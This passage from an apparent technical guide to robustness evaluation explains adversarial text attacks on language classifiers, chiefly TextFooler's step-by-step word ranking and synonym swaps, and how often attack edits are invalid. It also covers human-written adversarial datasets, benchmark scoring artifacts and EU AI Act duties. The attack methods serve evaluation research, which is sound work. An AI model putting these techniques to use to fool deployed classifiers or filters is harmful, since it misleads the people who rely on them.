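If $T(x)$ is the set of texts that the transformation can produce from $x$, and each constraint $C_j(x,x')$ is 1 for an acceptable edit and 0 otherwise, the attack searches the set

$$S(x)=\{x'\in T(x): C_1(x,x')=\dots=C_m(x,x')=1\}$$

for a text $x'$ that the model gets wrong. This is the set of allowed edits in the definition of worst-case accuracy. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) keeps the set fixed when it compares search methods. Otherwise, a method could look better only because it had more edits to choose from.

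Four of the attacks in the toolkit differ as follows:

| Attack | Edits | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonyms | Similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence | Most influential words first |
| BAE | Words that BERT suggests for a gap | Similar sentence | Most influential words first |
| DeepWordBug | Added, deleted, swapped or replaced letters | Few letters changed | Most influential words first |
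| Alzantot's attack | Synonyms | Few words changed, similar word, fluent text | Repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates |

### TextFooler step by step

Morris and colleagues illustrate TextFooler with the review "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT model classified as positive with 99% confidence. The steps below come from Jin and colleagues, but the intermediate numbers and synonyms are invented.

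**Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and asks the model to classify what is left. Let $F_y(x)$ be the model's score for answer $y$ on text $x$, and let $x_{\setminus w}$ be the text without word $w$. If $y$ is the correct answer, the importance of $w$ is

$$I_w=\begin{cases}F_y(x)-F_y(x_{\setminus w}) & \text{if the answer stays } y,\\[4pt] F_y(x)-F_y(x_{\setminus w})+F_z(x_{\setminus w})-F_z(x) & \text{if it changes to } z.\end{cases}$$

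Suppose deleting "perfect" lowers the positive score from 0.99 to 0.30, which makes the answer negative. The importance of "perfect" is then $0.69+0.69=1.38$. Deleting "performance" lowers the score only to 0.95, so its importance is 0.04. The program skips "by" and "the", because replacing such words tends to ruin the grammar.

To list substitutes for "perfect", the program takes up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the vector for "perfect". The vectors come from a set that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. The list might include "flawless", "spotless" and "perfection".

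The program filters the candidate words by part of speech and sentence similarity, as in the synonym check described earlier. It removes "perfection" because the word is a noun.

The program runs the model on each remaining version. If any of them change the answer, it picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. In this example, the model classified "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence. If no version had changed the answer, the program would have kept the substitute that lowered the positive score most and moved on to "performance".

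This kind of search is called greedy because it never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss a pair of substitutes that work together if neither looks best on its own. It also needs the model's confidence scores. Some attacks on image classifiers use only the model's final answer, but they need many more queries.

TextFooler's results from 2019 made it a standard attack. On samples of 1,000 items, it did the following to fine-tuned BERT models:

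| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Real or fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

These figures come from an old generation of models, and they overstate the damage because some edits changed the correct answer. The edits were also partly specific to the model under attack. Of the examples that had fooled BERT, two older sentiment models classified about 85% of the IMDB reviews correctly, while two older inference models classified only 55 to 58% of the SNLI pairs correctly. To find out how well a new model withstands the attack, an evaluator has to run the attack on that model.

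The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of model. Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on an older sentiment model that had 77.3% accuracy on clean text. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under the mildest attack and 2.2% under TextFooler. Anyone who had run only the mildest attack would have thought the model fairly robust, although the attacks allow different edits, so the mildest one doesn't necessarily use a poor search method.

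A small sample can mislead in the same way. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that an attack on RoBERTa had a 0% success rate and calls this complete resilience. The test had 20 questions, and RoBERTa got 13 of them wrong before the attack. Zero successes on the other seven are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35% ($1-0.05^{1/7}$, at 95% confidence).

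### Adding a misleading sentence

An attack can add a misleading sentence instead of replacing words. Jia and Liang tested models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a phrase from it. One question was "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", and the answer was Prague. A misleading addition would be "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it.

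A program generated such sentences by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, inventing an answer of the right type and combining the two into a statement. Five online workers corrected the grammar of each sentence, and three others removed any version that was unclear or contradicted the real answer. The attack tried the remaining versions on the model and kept the most damaging one.

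Across 16 published models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The score, called F1, measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Jia and Liang studied four of the models in more detail:

| Text added to the paragraph | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.7 |
| One approved sentence, picked at random | 43.4 |
| The most damaging approved sentence | 31.3 |
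| Ten words chosen by a long search, usually nonsense | 6.7 |

The random sentence caused 32 points of the 44-point drop without any queries to the model. Most of the attack's effect therefore came from a good guess that these models match words without checking what a sentence says. Challenge sets test guesses of this kind, so the result supports starting with them at least as much as it supports starting with an adversarial search.

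The long search for nonsense words lowered the targeted model's score far more than readable sentences did, but it affected the other models less. When the search targeted one model, that model scored 7.6, while the other three scored 54 to 61 on the same paragraphs. With readable sentences chosen against the same model, it scored 27.3 and the others scored 33 to 40. The nonsense seems to exploit peculiarities of the targeted model, while the sentences expose a weakness that all four share.

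Retraining one model on misleading sentences raised its score under the attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the misleading sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, barely better than before retraining. Carlini and colleagues warn that in image recognition, too, testing a model with the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness.

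### People writing against a live model

People can also search for adversarial examples. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues paid online workers to write hypotheses that a model would get wrong. Each worker saw a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to match and immediately saw the model's probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

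One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field," which a program that swaps synonyms would not have produced. The sentence follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral".

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and started again:

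| Round | Model | Confirmed errors, as a share of all items written | Average tries per passage | Median time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 125 seconds |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 8.1% | 6.4 | 189 seconds |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models with more training data | 8.6% | 6.4 | 157 seconds |

The third round used more varied passages, which may explain why the error rate didn't fall. The error rate on Wikipedia passages alone was 6.9%. The labels had to be checked because checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in the second round.

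*Dynabench* describes a website for running such rounds on several tasks, and argues that the worst case matters more than the average when a critical system deals with the public. Even in sentiment analysis, which some researchers thought was solved, 35.0% of the 19,975 items were confirmed errors. The method is expensive. An item in Adversarial NLI cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with $0.64 for MNLI and $0.50 for SNLI.

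### Does the search distort the measurement?

Bowman and Dahl (2021) object in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a collection of one model's errors is a poor test for comparing models. It leaves out every skill that model has mastered, even those other models may lack. It also favors models that differ from that model, whether or not they are better.

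A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. If a test set consists of typical errors by model A, the score of another model B is

$$1-P(B\text{ is wrong}\mid A\text{ is wrong}).$$

Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of ordinary items, and the new test consists of those items. A slightly better model is wrong on 9% of ordinary items, all of which A also gets wrong, so it scores 10% on the new test. A much worse model is wrong on 20%, but its errors are unrelated to A's, so it scores 80%.

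Adversarial NLI tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SNLI and MNLI. On MNLI, BERT scored 86.7% and RoBERTa 90.8%. On the first-round test, BERT scored zero because the test consisted entirely of its errors, while RoBERTa scored 47.6%. RoBERTa was the better model, but the 48-point gap came more from the workers writing examples to fool BERT than from the difference in quality between the models.

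Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined the problem with 18 models. They mostly studied a related method, which drops items from an existing test set if simple classifiers can solve them using one model's internal features. When they filtered MNLI with a strong model, no model scored above 45%, and the rankings became unstable. The filter also tended to keep items whose labels people disagree about. In smaller experiments on collections written against a live model, including Adversarial NLI, they again found that every model scored lower and that the target model's score dropped further. They draw no firm conclusion about that method because so few of these collections are available.

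*Dynabench* acknowledges the risk and proposes several remedies. Workers can write items against a group of differently built models, so that the items depend less on any one of them. Evaluators can keep the tests from all earlier rounds and add an ordinary test set, so that a model can't gain by losing an old skill. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) gives some theoretical support for repeated rounds. It shows that, under idealised conditions, three rounds can reduce a model's error from the order of $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon^2$, for instance from around 10% to around 1%. However, this result concerns building better models, and doesn't show that the collected items are a fair way to compare them.

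The objection is much weaker when the aim is to find out whether a particular model can be broken, because the items should then target that model. Evaluators can also compare models by the effort it takes to fool each one. Bowman and Dahl themselves suggest occasional competitions of this kind alongside ordinary benchmarks. The times and error rates from Adversarial NLI are a partial measure of this effort, though they also depend on the workers' skill and the passages.

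### What attacks reveal, and what they leave unexplained

A successful attack shows how close an ordinary input lies to a failure. If $d(x,x')$ counts the words that differ between two texts, the distance from $x$ to the nearest failure is

$$d^*(x)=\min\{d(x,x'):x'\in S(x),\ x'\text{ gets a wrong answer}\}.$$

The number of words an attack changes is an upper limit on the fewest changes that would cause an error, because a better search might need fewer. When TextFooler attacked BERT, it changed 6.1% of the words in the IMDB reviews, or roughly 13 words in an average-length review. A random check measures how often the sampled edits cause errors, but it doesn't estimate this minimum.

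TextFooler's first step also shows which words a decision depends on. In the invented figures above, the decision depends almost entirely on "perfect". But the ranking can miss important words when others support the same decision. If a review contains both "perfect" and "superb", deleting either one may change nothing, so both will look unimportant.

The cause of the error is harder to find. "Spotless" may have caused it because the word is rare, because the model's tokenizer split it into unfamiliar pieces, or because "spot" often appears in complaints about dirty hotel rooms. Testing these explanations would require trying "spotless" in other sentences and other rare words in this one, which amounts to writing a small challenge set. An attack is therefore a good source of hypotheses for the next stage, which may be the best practical reason to run one early.

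Successful attacks also don't show how often a model fails on a given kind of input. If numbers appear in 30% of the errors, the model may be bad with numbers, or the search may have produced many inputs with numbers. A challenge set avoids this problem because its author decides how many items of each kind to include. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had to label all 3,200 items in Adversarial NLI's three development sets by hand to find out which types of inference were hardest for models (*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*).

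Attacks designed to test one suspected weakness are easier to interpret. Jia and Liang expected a model that matches words to take its answer from the sentence they added, and this happened in 96.6% of the failures they analysed.

### Errors and manipulation in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, also separates accidental errors from deliberate ones. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its paragraph on robustness requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people. The next paragraph, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, output or performance. It lists inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the threats.

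Typo checks test the first duty and attacks test the second, so a company with only good typo results would have little evidence that its system resists manipulation. The article doesn't prescribe specific tests or their order, and it requires measures against manipulated inputs only "where appropriate".

Neither duty applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

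## Are the failures real?

Some recorded failures come from flaws in the test, not in the model. For example, some of TextFooler's edits changed the correct answer, and researchers have since measured how often this happens.

### How a test can be wrong

An edit can change the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that praised a film as "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler, an attack that is supposed to replace words with synonyms, turned this into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack even though most readers would also change their answer.

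Other edits produce text that no longer makes sense. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which TextFooler changed the news headline "Stocks Open Lower; Inflation Data Weighs" to "Arsenals Open Lower; Blowing Data Peso" and garbled the text below it just as badly. The model under attack, which had to name the topic, answered "sports" instead of "business", perhaps because Arsenal is a football club. GPT-4 still chose "business", so a check based only on the label would accept this item.

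The scoring can also reject a correct answer. Suppose the question is what a character in a story does for a living, and the stored answer is "a doctor". A model might answer "a doctor" to one wording of the question and "He works as a physician" to another. Both answers are right, but a script that counts shared words gives the second one no credit. The evaluator then records a failure that seems to come from the change in wording.

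### Why searches collect bad edits

Attacks are especially likely to turn up edits that change the correct answer. A sentiment model that made no mistakes would change its answer only when the correct answer changed, so every edit that "succeeded" against it would be an invalid test.

Even a low rate of bad edits can ruin a worst-case score. If a share $q$ of the allowed edits change the correct answer, and the attack tries $k$ of them independently, the chance that it tries at least one bad edit is

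$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With $q=2\%$ and $k=100$, this is 87%, so the perfect model would seem to fail on 87% of the items. A random check that uses the same edits and reports average accuracy would give it an error rate of only 2%.

If an attack is allowed to use invalid edits, such as ones that change the correct answer, accuracy after the attack is no longer an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy. The measured accuracy could be lower than the true worst case, and a company could reject a good model as a result.

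### TextFooler under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues measured how much of TextFooler's success depends on loose rules about which edits are allowed. They first asked people whether the edits preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot's attack averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers thought a good edit should reach. Earlier studies had often asked whether the two texts were "similar", but people may say yes for any two sentences that differ by only a few words.

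They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It searches in the same way, but a substitute must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word, and the edited text must have a similarity of at least 0.98 with the original text. A grammar checker also rejects edits that introduce errors. The researchers chose the two thresholds by testing which ones satisfied human judges. Against fine-tuned BERT models, the results were:

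| Dataset | Meaning score, original rules | Meaning score, strict rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not tested | not tested | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not tested | not tested | 95.1% | 14.8% |

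The rule on word similarity made the most difference. Removing it raised the attack success rate on the film-review sentences back to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

TextFooler's simple search might have missed good edits that the strict rules allowed. To test this, the researchers combined the same rules with the search method from Alzantot's attack, which used an average of 4,432 queries per sentence instead of 27. Success on the film-review sentences rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, so a weak search explains little of the drop.

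However, the strict rules probably exclude many good synonyms as well as bad ones, so 5 to 15% is a low estimate of how often harmless word changes can fool BERT. Some of the remaining failures are also hard to excuse. BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but called it positive when "film" became "films".

### How readers label the edited texts

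A more direct check is to have people label the edited texts without seeing the originals. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, did this with 378 readers and nine attacks that replace words. All the texts were reviews of at most 50 words, and each reader saw a mixture of edited and unedited ones:

| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer had altered the text |
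|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| A faster version of Alzantot's attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

The readers disagreed with the original label on 28% of the edited texts, but also on 11% of the unedited ones. The estimated share of damaged texts depends on what the edits did. If some edits reversed the sentiment and readers were otherwise as accurate as usual, about 22% of the texts were reversed. If the edits instead made some texts so unclear that readers had to guess, about 44% were unclear.

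Attacks differ greatly in how well their edits preserve the correct label. Readers did little better than guessing when they labelled texts edited by BAE. BAE uses BERT to choose words that fit a gap, and "terrible" fits as well as "wonderful" in "The film was ___". TextFooler's edits hardly changed the labels readers gave, although Morris and colleagues had found that the edits often changed the meaning. Both findings can be true because a review can lose much of its meaning and still sound favourable.

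TextFooler's edits are more likely to change the meaning in tasks that depend on exact wording. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people's accuracy on TextFooler's edits fell to 71.5% when they had to decide whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing. One edit turned "mechanical engineer" into "mechanised engineer". In the study by Gupta and colleagues, a person judged 35% of TextFooler's edits to MNLI pairs to be invalid, but only 12% of its edits to news items. An evaluator who has checked an attack on film reviews therefore can't assume that its edits will be as good for inference.

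Readers' suspicion that someone has edited a text matters only in some uses. A phishing email with strange wording may get past the filter but fool nobody. But Morris and colleagues point out that people who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't care. For an evaluator interested in ordinary mistakes, naturalness can be the wrong standard. A review full of typos looks odd, but customers write such reviews and expect the model to understand them.

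### Giving less weight to heavy edits

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, found even lower quality. Their annotators accepted only 20.0% of the edits from a synonym attack, 25.5% from an attack like BAE and 31.5% from a typo attack. They also rejected edits that changed the meaning but not the label, which may explain part of the difference from the readers' results above.

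Chen and colleagues doubt that automatic filters can solve the problem. They compared people's judgements with three common filters, based on grammar, sentence similarity and how predictable the text is, and none reliably separated good edits from bad ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with grammar. A checking program found errors in 17.7% of the edited texts, while people who compared the texts with the originals said the edits had introduced errors in 40.6%.

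Their toolkit, RobTest, keeps all the edits but gives less weight to heavy ones, which are more likely to be invalid. It applies eight kinds of edit, from typos to changes in sentence structure, at several strengths. At each strength it tries at least 100 versions of every item and reports both average-case and worst-case accuracy. Let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ be the accuracies from the heaviest edits to the lightest. Starting from $V_1=\theta_1$, the toolkit computes

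$$V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

and reports $V_n$. Suppose a model scores 20% under heavy edits, 50% under medium ones and 80% under light ones. With $\beta=0.5$, the values are 20%, then 35%, then 57.5%. A plain average would be 50%. By this formula, a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to heavy edits, although the paper describes it the other way round.

The method assumes that lighter edits are better, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that heavier edits were mostly less valid. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of words changed and whether readers gave the original label, but heavier edits did make the texts less clear. Changing a single word can reverse a review, as in Chen and colleagues' example of an attack that changed "love" to "hate" in "I love the way that it took chances". The weighting reduces the effect of bad edits on the score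 but can't remove it.

### From attack results to a fixed challenge set

Filtering can also turn the results of attacks into a test that anyone can reuse. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did this for five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. The procedure for edits to single words was:

1. Run several attacks on existing test items, using a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a group of RoBERTa models as targets.
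2. Keep an edit only if it fools all three targets.
3. Drop it if it changes more than 15% of the words.
4. Show it to five trained online workers. Keep it if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.

The researchers then added sentence-level edits and some handwritten items, including ones from CheckList and Adversarial NLI. They kept the 4,978-item test set secret so that nobody could train on it.

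The result is a challenge set, even though most of it came from attacks, because every new model gets the same items. These items mainly test weaknesses that BERT and RoBERTa share, so a new model with different weaknesses could do well on them and still be easy to attack.

The set is also open to Bowman and Dahl's objection that a test set built from some models' errors favours other models. Wang and colleagues cite ELECTRA in reply, which wasn't one of the targeted models. ELECTRA scored 93.2 on the ordinary tests and 41.7 on the new set, while a RoBERTa model scored 91.4 and 50.2. The selection didn't give ELECTRA an advantage over RoBERTa, but one model isn't enough to answer the objection.

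Wang and colleagues summarise their filtering by saying that around 90% of the attacks' examples change the meaning or mislead people. Their detailed figures support a weaker claim. Out of every 100 successful edits from the word-level attacks, on average:

| | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool all the targets | 61.5 | 41.4 |
| Changed too many words | 16.0 | 39.4 |
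| Workers didn't agree on a label | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Kept | 10.4 | 5.6 |

Most of the rejected edits were removed before anyone reviewed them. An edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid, so its removal isn't evidence of poor quality. The workers rejected about 12% of successful edits to film reviews and 14% of those to MNLI pairs.

Those are still large shares of what the workers saw, ranging across the five tasks from 53% for film reviews to 71% for MNLI. Some of this reflects ordinary disagreement. On unedited items, the workers' majority vote differed from the official label in 5% of film reviews and 15% of MNLI pairs.

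The workers were much less likely to reject typos than synonyms. Of the edits to film reviews they saw, they rejected 22% of the typo attack's and 63% of TextFooler's. On MNLI, the figures were 35% and 78%. A reader can usually work out which word a typo stands for, but can't recover the original word from a bad synonym.

Some researchers therefore avoid replacing words. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) change only single characters when they attack CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Most of their tests also exclude changes that create a new English word, since turning "cat" into "car" would change which picture is correct.

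### A stricter definition of attack success

Gupta and colleagues changed the formula for attack success so that bad edits no longer count. Let $f$ again be the model's answer, $O$ the correct answer and $\tilde x$ the edited version of $x$. For items the model got right at first, the usual attack success rate counts any edit with $f(\tilde x)\neq O(x)$ as a success.

The new definition adds two conditions. The correct answer must stay the same, and a separate program that looks for signs of an attack must fail to notice anything:

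$$f(\tilde x)\neq O(x)\quad\text{and}\quad O(\tilde x)=O(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \text{detector}(\tilde x)=\text{real}.$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly, and the attack changes its answer on 76 of the 80. The usual success rate is 76/80, or 95%. If 32 of the 76 edits changed which answer is correct, 44 real errors remain, and the rate falls to 44/80, or 55%. If the detector catches 39 of these, five are left, and the rate falls to 5/80, or about 6%.

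A detector that called every text an attack would bring the rate down to zero, so the researchers also report that the detector they used rejected 6.6% of ordinary texts on MNLI.

Adding a detector cut TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on MNLI, from 94.9% to 6%. The lower figure measures how well the model and detector work together, not how many of the failures were real. An edit that the detector catches can still cause the language model to make a real error. The detector was also a BERT model trained on TextFooler's own edits, which made them unusually easy to catch.

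Bad labels alone had a smaller effect. Averaged over 19 models, TextFooler's edits changed the correct answer on about 40% of MNLI items. If GPT2-XL was close to that average, bad labels explain at most about 40 points of its 89-point fall, and TextFooler still caused real errors on at least roughly half the items.

Even the 40% is uncertain, because GPT-4 judged the labels, and Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was wrong 10 to 20% of the time. Its label can also differ from the dataset's when an item's meaning hasn't changed. In one MNLI pair, a different attack changed "bait" to "bjit" in "Tommy took the bait of the treaty". The dataset's label was "neutral", but GPT-4 answered "contradiction", as did the model under attack. Under the new definition, the typo changed the correct answer, but GPT-4 would probably have answered "contradiction" without it. An evaluator can catch such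 cases by having the judge label the original item as well.

The sample was also small, at 100 MNLI items, so a measured rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13%.

### Scoring errors in prompt tests

For prompted models, scoring can affect the results more than the edits do. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how evaluators score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each. The versions had different instructions and answer formats, such as numbers instead of letters for the options, but the question stayed the same.

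They compared two ways of marking answers. The traditional way uses a script. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the script picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write a reply. For other benchmarks, it extracts the answer from the model's reply and compares it with the stored one. In the alternative, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checks whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

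The difference was largest for Gemma-2, a small open model, on science questions from the ARC benchmark. With traditional marking, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings of the four open models also became more stable. The average correlation between rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC, but from 0.15 to only 0.50 on GPQA, a much harder benchmark.

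An evaluator doesn't necessarily need a language model to judge answers. On a set of maths problems, a script that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as a language model judge's (0.959 against 0.965). Any method works if it accepts every correct way of writing an answer.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions in all 12 versions. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 73% of the questions overall, from 52% on GPQA to 88% on a set of short factual questions. They take this as evidence that wording has little effect. But on the other 27%, the model was right with some prompts and wrong with others. Scoring scripts can't explain these changes, which largely cancel out in the average.

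The 27% also sounds worse than it is, because a question counts if even one of its 12 versions produces a change. If each version independently had a 2.6% chance of producing a change, 27% of the questions would show at least one.

### Does this contradict Brittlebench?

Brittlebench found drops of several points for strong models, whereas Hua and colleagues concluded that sensitivity is mostly a marking error. Both findings may hold, because the studies changed different parts of the prompt. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question, while the most harmful edits in Brittlebench put typos or extra spaces into the text. A model that copes with new instructions may still misread a misspelled question.

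The results agree most where the edits are most similar. Claude Opus 4.5's score barely dropped on Brittlebench's paraphrases, which fits Hua and colleagues' view. GPT-5's score dropped more, which doesn't fit as well, but the size of that drop is very uncertain.

The models differ as well. Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three inexpensive commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Brittlebench included larger and newer models, so neither study's results simply correct the other's.

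Marking may still explain some of the drops in Brittlebench. Its main benchmarks are all multiple-choice, the format where traditional marking caused the most problems in Hua and colleagues' study. The most suspicious result is Llama 3.1 8B's large drop on prompts with added quotation marks. If the model knew the answers but replied in an unexpected form, the drop would be much smaller when a judge read the replies. Marking Brittlebench's replies both ways would show whether this happened.

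### What label checks cost

Adversarial attacks need label checks more than the other two kinds of test. Their searches favour bad edits, and people reject a large share of the results. Challenge sets need less extra work because their writers decide the correct answer when they write each item, and many have other people check it. Typo checks usually need only a few rules, such as leaving numbers alone, and a review of a sample. Synonym checks need a larger sample.

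The required care grows with the quality of the model. Suppose a share $q$ of the edits change the correct answer, and the model gets a share $e$ of the other edited items wrong. If it answers the changed items sensibly, the share of recorded failures that are false is

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)e}.$$

With $q=2\%$, this is 17% for a model with a 10% error rate, but 67% for a model with a 1% error rate. A typo test that was good enough for BERT may mostly measure errors in the test itself when the model is much stronger.

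At the pay rates in Adversarial GLUE, labels from five workers cost about $0.40 for a film review and $1.00 for an MNLI pair, before any fees. In the tests with 1,000 items, TextFooler changed BERT's answer on 745 film reviews and 755 MNLI pairs. Checking all of them at those rates would cost roughly $300 for the reviews and $755 for the pairs. For a small model like BERT, that is probably more than the computing costs.

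Workers reject so many edits that each confirmed failure costs more than a single check. At the rejection rates in Adversarial GLUE, a confirmed failure costs about $0.86 for a film review and $3.40 for an MNLI pair.

A sample is cheaper if the evaluator only needs an overall rate. Suppose an attack has an 87% success rate, and people judge 60% of a random sample of 200 successful edits to be valid, at a cost of $80 to $200. The corrected rate is $0.87\times0.60$, or about 52%, with a margin of error of 6 points. This is a low estimate, because the attack stopped at the first edit that worked and might have found a valid one if it had continued.

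The evaluator also has to check labels again each time an attack runs on a new model, while a fixed test needs only one round of checks for all models. A count of queries therefore understates how much more work attacks take than fixed tests, which strengthens the case for running the fixed tests first.

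## Does passing an easy test predict passing a hard one?

Failing an easy test can be enough to reject a model, but how well a pass predicts passing a harder test depends partly on how many tries the harder test allows. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the rewrites of any item. A check with one rewrite per item gives it an accuracy of 98%. If the failures are independent, the earlier formula for bad edits implies that a search over 100 such rewrites per item would find at least one failure for about 87% of items with the same model.

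Real failures aren't independent, because some items are much easier to break than others. A review that calls a film "wonderful" four times may survive almost any rewrite, while a lukewarm one may fail on many. If $f_i$ is the share of rewrites that make the model fail on item $i$, then $k$ random tries break an expected share of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-f_i)^k\right]$$

of the $n$ items. The average of $f_i$ is 2% in every row below, but the results of a long search are very different:

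| How the failures are spread | 1 try | 5 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item fails on 2% of its rewrites | 2% | 9.6% | 87% |
| Half the items fail on 4%, the rest never | 2% | 9.2% | 49% |
| A tenth of the items fail on 20%, the rest never | 2% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 2% of the items fail on every rewrite, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For random tries, the figure can therefore be at most 87%, and any clustering of the failures makes it lower. An evaluator who tries several rewrites per item can see some of this clustering, but a few tries aren't enough to predict the result of a long search. The first two rows differ by 0.4 points after five tries and by 38 points after 100.

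An adversarial attack can also find more failures than random edits would, because it uses the model's responses to choose its edits and may include kinds of edit that the easy test left out.

### Four paraphrases against a long search

The most detailed comparison of easy and hard tests on one recent model concerns Jev, which TypeSafe AI released on 15 September 2026. Jev is a decision model, which means that the user supplies a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. As Tang and Zheng (2026) note in *Typed Decision Models*, its architecture and training data aren't public, so nobody outside the company can say much about why it fails. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports clean accuracy of 95 to 99% on SST-2 and three other benchmarks.

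In October 2026, Lan and colleagues published DecisionRobust, which tests Jev on 16 groups of tasks. They attacked only items that Jev had answered correctly, and compared the attacks with two baselines. For the first, they sent Jev each unchanged item eight times, because it sometimes gives different answers to identical requests. For the second, another language model wrote four paraphrases of each item without seeing the correct answer or Jev's responses. An item counted as broken if any of its versions produced a wrong answer.

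The attacks used Jev's probabilities to guide their edits. Charmer, the one that needed the most queries, searches directly for characters to insert, delete or replace. SememePSO searches through combinations of word substitutions. For the label check, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each answered the edited item, and both had to give the original answer. The results on 98 SST-2 items included these:

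| Test | Items broken | After label checks | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text, sent eight times | 0% | | 8 |
| Four paraphrases | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4 |
| DeepWordBug (letters) | 22.4% | 18.4% | 115 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 30.6% | 12.2% | 329 |
| SememePSO (words) | 64.3% | 13.3% | 2,027 |
| Charmer (characters) | 94.9% | 59.2% | 5,756 |
| All eight attacks combined | 96.9% | 70.4% | |

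The query figures for the attacks are averages over SST-2 and three other datasets, so the cost on SST-2 alone may be different.

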